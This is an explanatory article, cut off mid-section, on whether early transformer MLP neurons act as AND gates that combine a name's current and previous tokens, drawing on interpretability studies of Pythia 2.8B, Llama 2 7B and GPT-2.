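# Early MLP neurons as AND gates on the current and previous token

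## The claim and the parts of a transformer it relies on

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Many names span several tokens. "Michael Jordan" takes two, and neither alone identifies the basketball player, since other people are named Michael or Jordan. A model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" must therefore combine the two tokens. A common account is that a single unit in one of the model's early layers does this. On this account, the unit is an AND gate, meaning that it is active only when both of its inputs are present, here "Jordan" as the current token and "Michael" as the previous one.

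The model has to combine the tokens selectively. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so a model that merely added up its associations for each token would mistake "Michael Duncan" for a basketball player. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts from December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied athletes and their sports because, they explained, a single name token is normally not enough to determine the sport.

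The same difficulty arises well beyond people's names. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of "social security", whose two tokens mean something quite different together than apart, and "Harvard", which is one token when a space comes before it and otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". Researchers use the term "detokenization" for combining several tokens into one representation of the word or name they spell.

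### Vectors, directions and attention

A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, each of which adds its output to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The residual stream has 2,560 dimensions at each position in Pythia 2.8B, the open model in which the Google DeepMind team studied facts about athletes, and 12,288 in GPT-3.

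A vector of that size can carry many pieces of information at once if each has its own direction, meaning a vector whose presence in the residual stream represents some property. Two kinds of direction matter for names: current-token directions, which identify the token at a given position ("this token is Jordan"), and previous-token directions, which identify the token before it ("the previous token is Michael"). The dot product of a direction with the residual stream measures how strongly that direction is present. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. With convenient scaling, it is 1 if the property holds and 0 if it does not.

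The two kinds of direction have to differ even for the same word. Addition ignores order, so a model with only one "Michael" direction and one "Jordan" direction would get the same sum for "Michael Jordan" and "Jordan Michael". In Google DeepMind's description of Pythia 2.8B, the vectors for first names and surnames occupy separate ranges, which keeps the first name "Duncan" distinct from the surname "Duncan".

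The idea that models represent properties as directions is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Gurnee and colleagues defend it by arguing that directions are easy for a network to compute with. Most of a transformer's operations are additions and multiplications, so a later layer can pick up a property by projecting onto its direction, whereas a more complicated code would take extra parameters to decode. They admitted in 2023 that the direct evidence was slim. One encouraging case they cite is a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could at first recover the state of the board from the model's activations only with a non-linear classifier. Follow-up work found that the model did represent the board as directions when researchers described each square as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

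A token's embedding depends only on that token, so the residual stream at "Jordan" initially contains nothing about "Michael". Each attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic operation as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. In GPT-type models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so information about both halves of the name can be combined at "Jordan" or a later token, but not at "Michael".

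### Neurons and thresholds

MLP layers move nothing between positions. Each performs the same calculation on every position's vector separately, and it does so through a large number of neurons: 10,240 per layer in Pythia 2.8B, and just under 50,000 in GPT-3. For a single neuron the calculation is

a = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the residual stream at that position after a normalizing step. The vector w holds the neuron's input weights, b is a constant called the bias, and the whole quantity inside the brackets is the pre-activation. The function σ is non-linear and turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation, a. Finally the neuron multiplies a second vector, its output weights, by a and adds the result to the residual stream. An activation of zero adds nothing.

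A neuron needs its non-linear function to act as an AND gate. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, point out that a purely linear unit that gives a high value for Michael Jordan will also respond somewhat to Michael Phelps and Alexis Jordan. The simplest fix is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns zero for any negative number and leaves positive numbers unchanged. With a negative bias added, the neuron outputs zero unless the dot product exceeds a threshold.

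Pythia and many other models use a smoother function, the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU). *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) approximates it closely as sigmoid(1.7x) · x, where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. GELU looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and it dips a little below zero for moderately negative inputs. Google DeepMind treats it as a "soft ReLU" that can implement an AND gate reasonably well. Gurnee and colleagues mostly reason the same way, but speculate that the curved part near zero may let a model express more complicated functions than a simple cut-off would.

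Superposition means representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions, where a feature is any recognizable property of the input. It is possible because a high-dimensional space can hold a great many almost perpendicular directions. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, their dot products are small but not zero, which causes interference between features.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cats' heads and the fronts of cars. Superposition among neurons makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one feature.

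### The claim in four parts

The AND-gate account consists of four separate claims about what happens at the last token of a familiar two-token name. Attention adds the previous-token direction to the current-token direction already present. A neuron in an early MLP layer has input weights that point along both directions. Its bias cancels the input from either direction alone, so the neuron becomes active only if both are present. Its output weights then add what the model has learned about the person to the residual stream.

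1. Attention sums the two identities at one position. After the first layers the residual stream at "Jordan" contains the direction for "Jordan" as current token and the direction for "Michael" as previous token.
2. A single neuron reads both. Its input weights have a large dot product with each of the two directions.
3. The neuron's threshold makes an AND. Bias and non-linear function together keep the neuron at or near zero for "Michael Phelps" and "Alexis Jordan" and let it fire for "Michael Jordan".
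4. The neuron's output writes what the model has stored about the name. In Sanderson and Sun's example the output weights point along a "basketball" direction, and they could include the Chicago Bulls and the number 23 as well.

These three parts are worth separating because evidence for one often doesn't support the next. The first is a claim about attention, and it could be true of a model in which no neuron behaves like a gate. The second is weak by itself, because a neuron that reads both directions without an effective threshold only adds them, so half a name produces half the response. The third part is what makes the account distinctive. Testing it requires measuring the neuron's response not only to "Michael Jordan" but also to names that pair each half with a different partner, and to names that contain neither half.

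The fourth part can fail even if the other three hold. A neuron might detect the name perfectly but write only a direction meaning "this is Michael Jordan", leaving later layers to connect him to basketball. Gurnee and colleagues raise a related possibility for landmarks. A neuron that detects "Eiffel Tower" may write "is in Paris" alongside "is the Eiffel Tower", but the "is in Paris" direction could also be just the average of the directions for the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and other Paris landmarks. Identifying the landmark and placing it in Paris would then not be two separate steps.

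### Where the claim comes from

The account developed over about two years. It began when Elhage and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, noticed that many neurons in early layers respond to words or phrases of several tokens. They introduced the word "de-tokenization" for this in June 2022. One neuron fired on the final token of "Trend|ing", in effect mapping the two pieces to the word "Trending". Other early neurons responded to a single token only in a particular context. For example, three separate neurons responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English.

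Elhage and colleagues found these neurons in models where they had replaced the standard activation function with their own, the softmax linear unit, which was designed to push each feature towards a neuron of its own. They reported almost no progress with early MLP neurons in ordinary models, despite considerable effort. They judged how interpretable a neuron was from the text on which it fired most strongly, and later added a caveat to the paper because such examples show only what a neuron responds to when it is strongly active. Their findings therefore establish that some neurons respond strongly to a multi-token word, at least in models built to encourage them, but not that these neurons stay silent on everything else, as a gate should.

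Gurnee and colleagues studied seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and looked, among other things, for neurons that respond to compound words. They describe the mechanism in a question-and-answer appendix, where they discuss what MLP layers might do in general. They take up an earlier proposal that these layers work as a key-value store, in which each neuron detects a certain pattern (its key) and writes certain content in response (its value). If the residual stream contains both "Eiffel" and "Tower", a neuron's key could be the sum of those two features, and its value could be the information that the current token is in Paris. They give the formula for the gate as ReLU(x + y − 1).

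In a neighbouring answer, Gurnee and colleagues explained where the two inputs come from. To detect "social security", a neuron needs only a head that attends to the previous token, which supplies "social", and the embedding of the current token, which supplies "security". All four parts of the claim had therefore been published by 2023. But Gurnee and colleagues were answering a question about possible conceptual models, and thresholding was only one of the roles they proposed for the non-linear function. Another was saturation, where a neuron turns many small pieces of evidence, such as evidence that a text is Python code, into something close to a yes or a no. They also thought some neurons might distinguish different uses of one token, as the "die" neurons do. They gave the "Eiffel" plus "Tower" neuron as an illustration and did not claim to have found it.

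Half a year later, Google DeepMind's Fact Finding posts made the idea testable. They named it "single-step detokenization" and used Michael Jordan as the example, with the formula ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1). Since a model is unlikely to reserve one neuron for every athlete, the team tested a version that allows for superposition. In this version, each neuron fires for many athletes and each athlete activates many neurons, so the correct facts add up while the errors tend to cancel. Each neuron still computes an AND by itself, directly from the name tokens, so a single MLP layer could in principle be enough. The team stated the hypothesis in this strong form to get definite predictions, without expecting it to be exactly right, and concluded from experiments on Pythia 2.8B that it was "clearly false".

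Most people who know this account probably learned it from Grant Sanderson's August 2024 3Blue1Brown lesson on MLP layers, which Justin Sun adapted as text. Sanderson uses Michael Jordan as the running example. He assumes that the first name Michael, the last name Jordan and basketball each have a direction, and that the three directions are nearly perpendicular. One neuron's input weights are the sum of the two name directions, and its bias is −1. A ReLU clips the result, and the output weights are the basketball direction. The lesson explains very clearly how an MLP layer could store a fact, which is all Sanderson meant it to do. Near the end, he adds a caveat that is less well known than the diagram: in real models, individual neurons "very rarely represent a single clean feature like Michael Jordan", probably because of superposition.

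Recent work has revived a looser version of the account. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how models assemble English words from their pieces. They used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another to see what information that output carries. In Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, they trace the process to two stages in layer 1. Attention passes on a signal specific to the earlier tokens, and the MLP combines that signal with the embedding of the current token. They report the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, though the stages span more layers in some models than in others. These results are good evidence for the first part of the claim but much weaker evidence for the second and third, because an MLP layer as a whole can combine two tokens without any single neuron acting as a gate.

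## How the previous token's identity reaches the current position

Before any neuron can respond to "Michael Jordan" as a pair, attention has to bring "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". For athletes' names, Google DeepMind researchers reduced this step in Pythia 2.8B to a sum of two vectors. Busigin and Pinter traced it through individual attention heads in Llama 2 7B, using ordinary English words that they had split in two. Both teams number layers from zero, so "layer 1" below is the model's second layer.

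### What an attention head copies

An attention head at "Jordan" first computes how much to take from each position. It multiplies the residual stream at "Jordan" by one matrix to get a query, and the residual stream at each position up to and including "Jordan" by another matrix to get a key. The dot product of the query with a position's key is that position's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. A head attends to "Michael" when its weight on that position is large.

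Two more matrices determine what the head writes. The value matrix compresses the vector at "Michael", and the output matrix expands the result back to the full width of the residual stream. The head does the same for every other position, averages the results using the attention weights, and adds the average to the residual stream at "Jordan". Leaving aside normalization, the residual stream after a first-layer head has done this is

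x = e(Jordan) + α · e(Michael)VO + other terms

where e(Jordan) and e(Michael) are the two embeddings, α is the attention weight on "Michael", and V and O are the value and output matrices. The second term is the previous-token direction, scaled by α. If the head puts 0.6 of its weight on "Michael", the copy arrives at six-tenths strength, and the remaining 0.4 goes to material from other positions, which may include "Jordan" itself.

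Since x is a sum, a neuron's dot product with it splits into one part from each token. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, writes out the attention part for the first layer of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). Each head contributes a weighted average, over the tokens it attends to, of the dot product between the token's transformed vector and the neuron's input weights. Gibson used this formula to study heads that spread their attention over long stretches of text, and found neurons that respond to the general character of a passage, such as one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. For a head that attends almost entirely to the previous token, the average is approximately the previous token's dot product.

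The normalizing step before the MLP layer complicates this slightly. It divides the vector by a scale that depends on everything in it, so the contributions from "Michael" and "Jordan" are not fully independent. Gibson found that the scale varies little once the current token and its position are fixed, so treating the contributions as additive is a good approximation in that model.

### Why the copy needs a subspace of its own

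The value and output matrices also distinguish "Duncan" the first name from "Duncan" the surname. They change the vector copied from the previous token, so a neuron can have a large weight on "Duncan" as a surname and none on "Duncan" as a first name. For this to work for every name at once, the copied vectors must occupy a different subspace (a smaller set of directions within the residual stream) from the current-token vectors. Some overlap between the two subspaces would not prevent this from working, but it would make the two kinds of direction slightly similar.

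The copy is also compressed. In GPT-2 Small, each of a layer's twelve heads passes information through a space one-twelfth as wide as the residual stream, so one head can't carry every detail of an embedding. Several heads may each carry part of it. In Llama 2 7B, the three most important heads achieve much more together than separately, as the experiments below show.

### How a head comes to attend to the previous token

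A head can favour a token because of its position, its identity, or both. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) separated these influences in the first layer of GPT-2 Small in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. The model adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so the attention score splits into terms for the tokens, the positions, and combinations of the two. The researchers could calculate all of these terms from the weights, without running the model on any text.

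With "Jackson" as the current token, they scored all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as possible earlier tokens. Head 7 gave its three highest scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". They then checked, across the whole vocabulary, whether head 7 gives high scores to tokens that often precede the current one in a large collection of web text. Its AUROC was 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Head 1 scored 0.40. It favours earlier copies of the current token, which does little to help assemble a name.

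The position terms favour nearby tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position and another oscillates, but after the softmax almost all the attention is on the last few tokens. Head 7's behaviour on real text largely matched the prediction from the weights. Gibson also found local heads in this layer, and reported that the positional preferences of first-layer heads depend only weakly on the current token's identity.

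The token terms are a problem for the simple account. If head 7 attends more to "Michael" because the current token is "Jackson", then α depends on both tokens, and attention has already partly combined them before any neuron is involved. We therefore have to measure whether a plain sum is good enough. Kamoda and colleagues analyzed attention scores, which show where heads attend but not what they write or how much later layers depend on it. They also acknowledge that they haven't explained how the model switches the mechanism off for words that are already a single token.

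Attention to nearby tokens is common in early layers of other models too. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, measured the share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Microsoft Phi families, and found that it was higher in early layers than in later ones. This is consistent with early heads assembling words and names, although local attention could serve other purposes.

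### The first MLP layer in Pythia sees one token

In each layer of GPT-2 and Llama 2, attention runs first, so the MLP reads a residual stream that includes that layer's attention output. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input, and the layer adds both outputs to the residual stream.

In layer 0 that input is just the token embedding, so the first MLP layer at "Jordan" receives only "Jordan", even though attention heads in the same layer may be copying "Michael" in parallel. Google DeepMind points out that replacing this MLP layer with a second table of token embeddings, listing its output for every token in the vocabulary, would not change the model's predictions. Lad and colleagues likewise describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding.

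No neuron in Pythia's first MLP layer (layer 0) can be an AND gate on two tokens, whatever its weights, because Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer. The earliest such a neuron can appear is MLP layer 1. This restriction applies only to models with parallel layers.

### Athletes' names in Pythia 2.8B

Google DeepMind wanted a narrow task that a language model could do for many names, so the team took several thousand athletes from the database Wikidata and asked Pythia 2.8B to complete a sentence naming each one's sport. Each prompt began with one worked example, that Tiger Woods plays golf. The team included an example because it made the model much better at the task, and used golf because it favoured none of the three sports under study (baseball, basketball and American football). The team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability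 above 50%. Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could do this for many athletes.

This filter makes the full model 100% accurate on the remaining athletes by construction, and the team admits that it probably introduced some bias. If the model picked one of the three sports at random for each of a thousand athletes, about 333 picks would be right, and selecting only on correct answers would keep those athletes. Requiring a probability above 50% reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The model may also be able to predict some athletes' sports from half of the name, which wouldn't require an AND.

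The researchers then simplified the model piece by piece, checking after each change how many athletes it still classified correctly. They started with the later layers, where they traced the influence of individual heads and found that head 20 in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the name. They multiplied this head's value and output matrices by the vectors the model uses to predict "baseball", "basketball" and "football", which gave a linear readout with one score for each sport. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this readout lowered accuracy only to 98%. Because the readout comes from the model's own weights, it is much less likely to have learned the answers itself than one trained on the athletes.

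The same readout was about 90% accurate by layer 6 and improved little after about layer 8. The model has therefore mostly identified the sport at the last token of the name long before it has to predict a word. Accuracy fell only slightly when the team removed the worked example and gave the model just a start-of-text marker and the name, so the model does this even when the prompt doesn't mention sport.

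Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages did little damage to performance, but removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 ruined it. So for these names, almost all the necessary copying takes place in the first two layers. After that, a stack of MLP layers processes a single vector.

| Reduced circuit in Pythia 2.8B | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full model | 100% (by selection) |
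| Linear readout in place of layers 16 onwards | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 onwards, readout after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, readout after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, readout after layer 6, with the average output of MLP layer 1 | 81% |

The last row shows the effect of replacing the output of MLP layer 1 with its average. This is the only remaining MLP layer that could combine the two names during the copying stage. The layer does contribute, since the replacement lowers accuracy by four percentage points, but the circuit still gets most athletes right without it. Without MLP layer 1, and with MLP layer 0 acting only as a second embedding table, the first two layers do little more than embed each token and move the results between positions.

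One source of interaction is still left, the dependence of α on both tokens. For athletes with exactly two name tokens, the team removed this too by freezing every attention weight at its average. Accuracy hardly changed. The copying stage had now become a literal sum:

x = first(Michael) + last(Jordan) + constant

"First" and "last" are lookup tables with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the constant comes from the start-of-text marker. The vector for a surname is its embedding plus the output of MLP layer 0 for that token. The vector for a first name such as "Michael" has two parts. One is its embedding, passed through the value and output matrices of the layer 0 heads. The other is its embedding plus its MLP layer 0 output, passed through the layer 1 heads. Each head's contribution is weighted by its average attention from the surname to the first name.

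The whole reduced circuit, called the effective model below, consists of this sum, MLP layers 2 to 6 and the linear readout. Its ability to classify most two-token names is strong evidence for additive input. A sum of two lookup tables can't compute an AND, so any information about the pair that isn't in either token alone must come from the MLP layers that follow. Attention in Pythia 2.8B, and therefore α, may well depend on both tokens, but the circuit doesn't need that dependence to classify most of these names.

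Accuracy in the eighties is less impressive given that random guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time and, as Google DeepMind notes, the embedding of a surname often carries some hint of the sport. The team suspected that longer names would also reduce to a sum but did not test this. Some longer names may work differently, since head 20 sometimes attends to an earlier token of the name, perhaps because the model has already identified the athlete by then.

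### Split words in Llama 2 7B

Names are hard to use in experiments because nobody knows in advance what vector the model should end up with for "Michael Jordan". Busigin and Pinter instead took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token, such as "table", and split them into two, such as "ta" and "ble". They used the model's vector for the whole word as the correct answer for the split one.

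Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece of the split word and the residual stream at the intact word, taken at layer 30 of 32. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Canonicity tracks behaviour reasonably well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token matched its choice for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. For example, splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" leads to sensible continuations such as "technology", but splitting it into "advance" and "d" leads to "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had begun the word "draft" or "diet".

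Busigin and Pinter then built two sets of more than 6,000 pairs of splits, in which one word succeeds and the other fails. In the first set, both words end in the same token. For example, "po" + "or" has a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" + "or" has 0.48. Since the token at the last position is identical, any difference between the words must arrive there through attention. In the second set, both words begin with the same token, so attention has the same first token to copy. Splitting after "fo" gives a score of 0.94 for "folder" but only 0.51 for "food".

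For the pairs that share their last token, the researchers patched one component's output at a time from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how far this moved "error" towards the model's vector for "poor", where 0% means no movement and 100% means that the patched run matches the successful one. Nothing before layer 1 had any effect. The attention output of layer 1 moved it 53% of the way, more than any other component. With this patch, the model predicted the intact word's most likely next token 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word raised the figure only to 3.9%.

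Most of the effect comes from three heads in that layer. Head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together close 7%. All three together close 39%, which is more than the sum of those two effects, so later layers respond more than proportionally to the heads' combined output. Patching the value vectors at the first token reproduced almost all of the effect, while patching queries, keys or attention weights had almost no effect. The effect therefore comes from the content the heads carry, not from a change in where they attend, which is consistent with the result of freezing attention in Pythia.

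The pairs with a shared first token show that this content identifies the previous token. Swapping the attention output of layer 1 within such a pair closed only 1% of the gap, because the two outputs were already nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. For head 27 the similarity was 0.998, against 0.144 between words with different first tokens. Head 27 therefore writes a previous-token direction, a vector that is almost the same after "fo" whatever the second token is, but very different after another first token. The outputs of the other two heads vary more with the second token, with similarities of 0.923 and 0.834.

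The output of the three heads only slightly resembles the embedding of the intact word. Their average cosine similarity is 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. This small similarity is probably not an accident, because two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. It also predicts moderately well which splits succeed (a rank correlation of 0.52). Attention thus delivers the identity of the first token and a little information about the right word, and the MLP layers have to build the rest of the word's representation.

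To check whether layer 1 attention has this much influence on any two tokens, Busigin and Pinter ran the same patch on 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences, in pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences, compared with 50.8% for split words. Information about the earlier word must therefore reach "cat" mainly through other layers. It is unclear whether names behave more like ordinary sequences or split words. "Michael Jordan" consists of two complete words, like "the cat", but has a meaning that neither part supplies, like a split word. The experiments can't determine which similarity matters, because a name has no single-token version to compare against, and the researchers list naturally multi-token names and words as an open question.

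Words split into more than two tokens show how a first name might reach the end of a longer surname. Each middle token passes information along within a window of two or three layers, and the window comes about one layer later for each step along the word. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions at layer 2, canonicity at the end fell by 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. Information from the first token can still reach the last one directly, so the relays supplement direct copying. Even in six-token words, the layers up to layer 6 were enough to close 80% of the gap.

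### Twelve models and two speeds

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main tests in twelve models with between 410 million and 7.1 billion parameters, none of them newer than 2024. All twelve show the same two stages, attention and then MLP, but the number of layers involved varies with the model's positional encoding, which is how it represents the order of tokens.

Six of the models, including Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Pythia, use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that the attention score reflects the distance between two tokens. Five others, from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, add a learned vector for each absolute position. Patching the whole residual stream at the second token of a two-token word closed 80% of the gap by layers 1 to 3 in the rotary models, but only by layers 5 to 10 in the models with learned vectors.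 The twelfth model, BLOOM-7B1, lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. It reached 80% at layer 5 for two-token words and considerably later for longer ones.

No other property that varied among the models matches this split. The fast and slow groups overlap in width, depth, number of parameters, training data, tokenizer and activation function. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head with access to relative distance can pick out "one token back" in a single step, whereas a model with absolute positions must first work out which position that is. They have not tested this explanation, and the slow group contains only three families, so something else those families share could be responsible.

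The rotary result agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that Pythia 2.8B needs no attention after layer 1 to identify athletes. The GPT-2 result is harder to reconcile with the first-layer weights that Kamoda and colleagues analysed. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, patching the residual stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, so most of what determines the word arrives later. The smallest GPT-2 may differ from the larger versions, or a head may attend to the right token in the first layer without contributing much to the finished word. In models of this kind, a neuron in the first few layers would have little information about the previous token to combine with the current one.

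## How one neuron turns a sum into an AND

Once attention has added "Michael" to "Jordan", a neuron has to respond to the sum but not to either part alone. In the version Sanderson and Sun describe, the neuron does this by subtracting a constant and setting any negative result to zero.

Let M be the previous-token direction for "Michael" and J the current-token direction for "Jordan". Suppose the two are perpendicular and scaled so that each dot product with the residual stream is 1 or 0. If the neuron's input weights are M + J, its weighted sum is

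w · x = M · x + J · x

The sum is 2 for "Michael Jordan", 1 for a name that matches one half, and 0 for a name that matches neither. Adding a bias of −1 gives pre-activations of 1, 0 and −1.

| Name | Weighted sum | Pre-activation | After ReLU | After GELU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.16 |

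The gate needs both the bias and the ReLU. With the bias alone, the outputs are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the neuron still only adds 1 for each matching token. If its output weights pointed along the "basketball" direction, it would subtract basketball from every name that contains neither token, including Tim Duncan's. The ReLU alone leaves the sums at 2, 1, 1 and 0, because none of them is negative.

If a neuron only adds, its responses to "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" have the same total as its responses to "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", since both pairs contain the same four tokens in the same positions. For the ReLU gate, the totals are 1 and 0. Google DeepMind bases its measure of AND-like behaviour, the non-linear excess, on this kind of difference between totals.

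### Where the threshold can lie

Real tokens won't contribute exactly 1 each. Let p be the previous token's contribution to the weighted sum, c the current token's contribution, and θ the threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed. A ReLU neuron is an AND gate for the pair if

max(p, c) ≤ θ < p + c

The left-hand condition keeps the neuron from firing when only one token is present, and the right-hand condition lets it fire when both are. A threshold can satisfy both conditions only if both contributions are positive.

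The range of workable thresholds is as wide as the smaller contribution. If attention copies "Michael" at 60% strength, p is 0.6 while c is still 1, so θ must lie between 1 and 1.6. A larger weight on M could restore p to 1, but it would also amplify anything else in the residual stream that overlaps with M.

When two inputs have equal strength, a threshold of one and a half times that strength lies midway between the sum for one active input and the sum for both. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) uses this setting in a small arithmetic network with weights set by hand. One of its gates should open only if the current token is a number and attention has found a minus sign nearby. Each condition has a weight of 100 and the bias is −150, so the gate receives +50 when both hold and −50 when only one does. A sigmoid turns these values into almost exactly 1 and 0. The example shows that a network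 can combine the current token with something attention has fetched in this way, but not whether training produces such gates.

### ReLU and GELU

GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. When the full name is present, z = 1 and the neuron outputs 0.84, slightly less than the 1 a ReLU neuron would output. When neither token is present, z = −1 and the output is −0.16, so the neuron subtracts 0.16 times its output weights.

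*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that the distortion is bounded for every function that, like GELU, multiplies its input by a suitable gate value between 0 and 1. For both positive and negative inputs, the output lies between zero and the input.

Scaling up the weights and bias makes a GELU neuron behave more like a ReLU neuron, because it moves the pre-activations away from the curved region around zero. With the original weights and a threshold of 1.5, the neuron is a poor AND gate: it outputs only 0.35 for the full name and −0.15 for each half-match. If the weights and bias are four times as large, the pre-activations are 2 for the full name, −2 for half-matches and −6 for no match. The outputs are then 1.95, −0.05 and almost exactly 0.

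The negative part of GELU could also help compute the AND. Google DeepMind raises the possibility that a neuron outputs roughly zero for "Michael Jordan" and negative values for "Michael Smith" and "Keith Jordan". For example, with weights of 0.75 on each direction and a bias of −1.5, the neuron outputs 0 for the full name, −0.17 when only one token matches and −0.10 when neither does. The usual gate instead gives the full name a positive output. Because GELU never falls below about −0.17, the output weights would have to be large for the negative values to have much effect.

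Small negative outputs can matter in trained models. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reversed the sign of negative outputs in a selected 2% of neurons in each layer, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Reversing the sign did more damage than removing the negative outputs, so part of the harm comes from adding misleading values. This is a good reason to check before treating negative outputs as zero, although the experiment wasn't about names and doesn't show that any neuron uses negative values to compute an AND.

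### What noise does to the gate

At a threshold of 1, "Jordan" alone brings the neuron's weighted sum exactly to the threshold. The neuron then stays off only if the rest of the residual stream adds zero or less to that sum, so noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative will make it fire half the time.

Raising the threshold to 1.5 puts a lone "Jordan" 0.5 below it and "Michael Jordan" 0.5 above it. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, that margin is two standard deviations, and noise pushes each input across the threshold about 2.3% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the margin is one standard deviation, and this happens about 16% of the time.

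| Threshold | Standard deviation of noise | Fires on a lone "Jordan" | Misses "Michael Jordan" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 16% |

These percentages make the lower threshold look worse than it is, because a ReLU neuron that fires by accident usually fires weakly. With noise of 0.25 and a threshold of 1, "Jordan" alone produces an average output of 0.1, about a tenth of the response to the full name. With a threshold of 1.5, it produces about 0.4% of the full response. Later layers might work despite an error of a tenth, especially if other neurons add evidence about the same name.

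The midpoint isn't always the best threshold either. Suppose "Jordan" follows some other token twenty times as often as it follows "Michael". With a threshold of 1.5 and noise of 0.25, nearly a third of the neuron's firings on "Jordan" would be false, even though it fires on only 2.3% of the cases without "Michael". Raising the threshold to 1.75 would cut the false share to about 3%, but the neuron would miss 16% of the cases of "Michael Jordan".

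Heavy noise is a serious problem because most text contains neither token. With a threshold of 1.5, a position with neither token falls 1.5 short. Noise of 0.25 will almost never push it over the threshold, but noise of 0.5 will do so about once in 740 positions. "Michael Jordan" is surely much rarer than that in ordinary text, so at the higher noise level most of the neuron's firings would occur where neither name appears.

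Some of this noise is interference from other features in the residual stream. In Pythia 2.8B's 2,560 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.02. The neuron reads two directions, so one unrelated feature at full strength adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.028. If the features are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of their number, reaching 0.25 with about 80 features and 0.5 with about 320.

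But learned directions aren't random, and some may overlap much more. Sanderson and Sun count directions 85 degrees apart as nearly perpendicular, although their dot product is 0.087. Six active features at that angle to one of the name directions, with overlaps of the same sign, would together exceed the margin of 0.5.

Normalization and attention cause a different kind of error because they scale the inputs. If the normalizing step divides by a number one-third larger than usual, the total from "Michael" and "Jordan" drops from 2 to 1.5, and the neuron no longer fires. If it divides by a number one-third smaller, "Jordan" alone reaches 1.5, and a little noise can make the neuron fire. Gibson found that this scale varies little for a given token and position in GPT-2 Small, which suggests that such large swings may be uncommon there.

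Variation in attention changes only the contribution from the copied token. With the threshold at 1.5 and "Jordan" contributing 1, the neuron stops firing once the contribution from "Michael" falls to 0.5. If the head gives the previous token half its usual weight, the neuron does not fire on the name, even without interference from other features.

### Gated neurons multiply two sums

Pythia's neurons have a single set of input weights, as in the account so far. Llama 2 7B, in which Busigin and Pinter traced split words, has gated neurons, and so do most current open models. Noam Shazeer tested this design in transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results:

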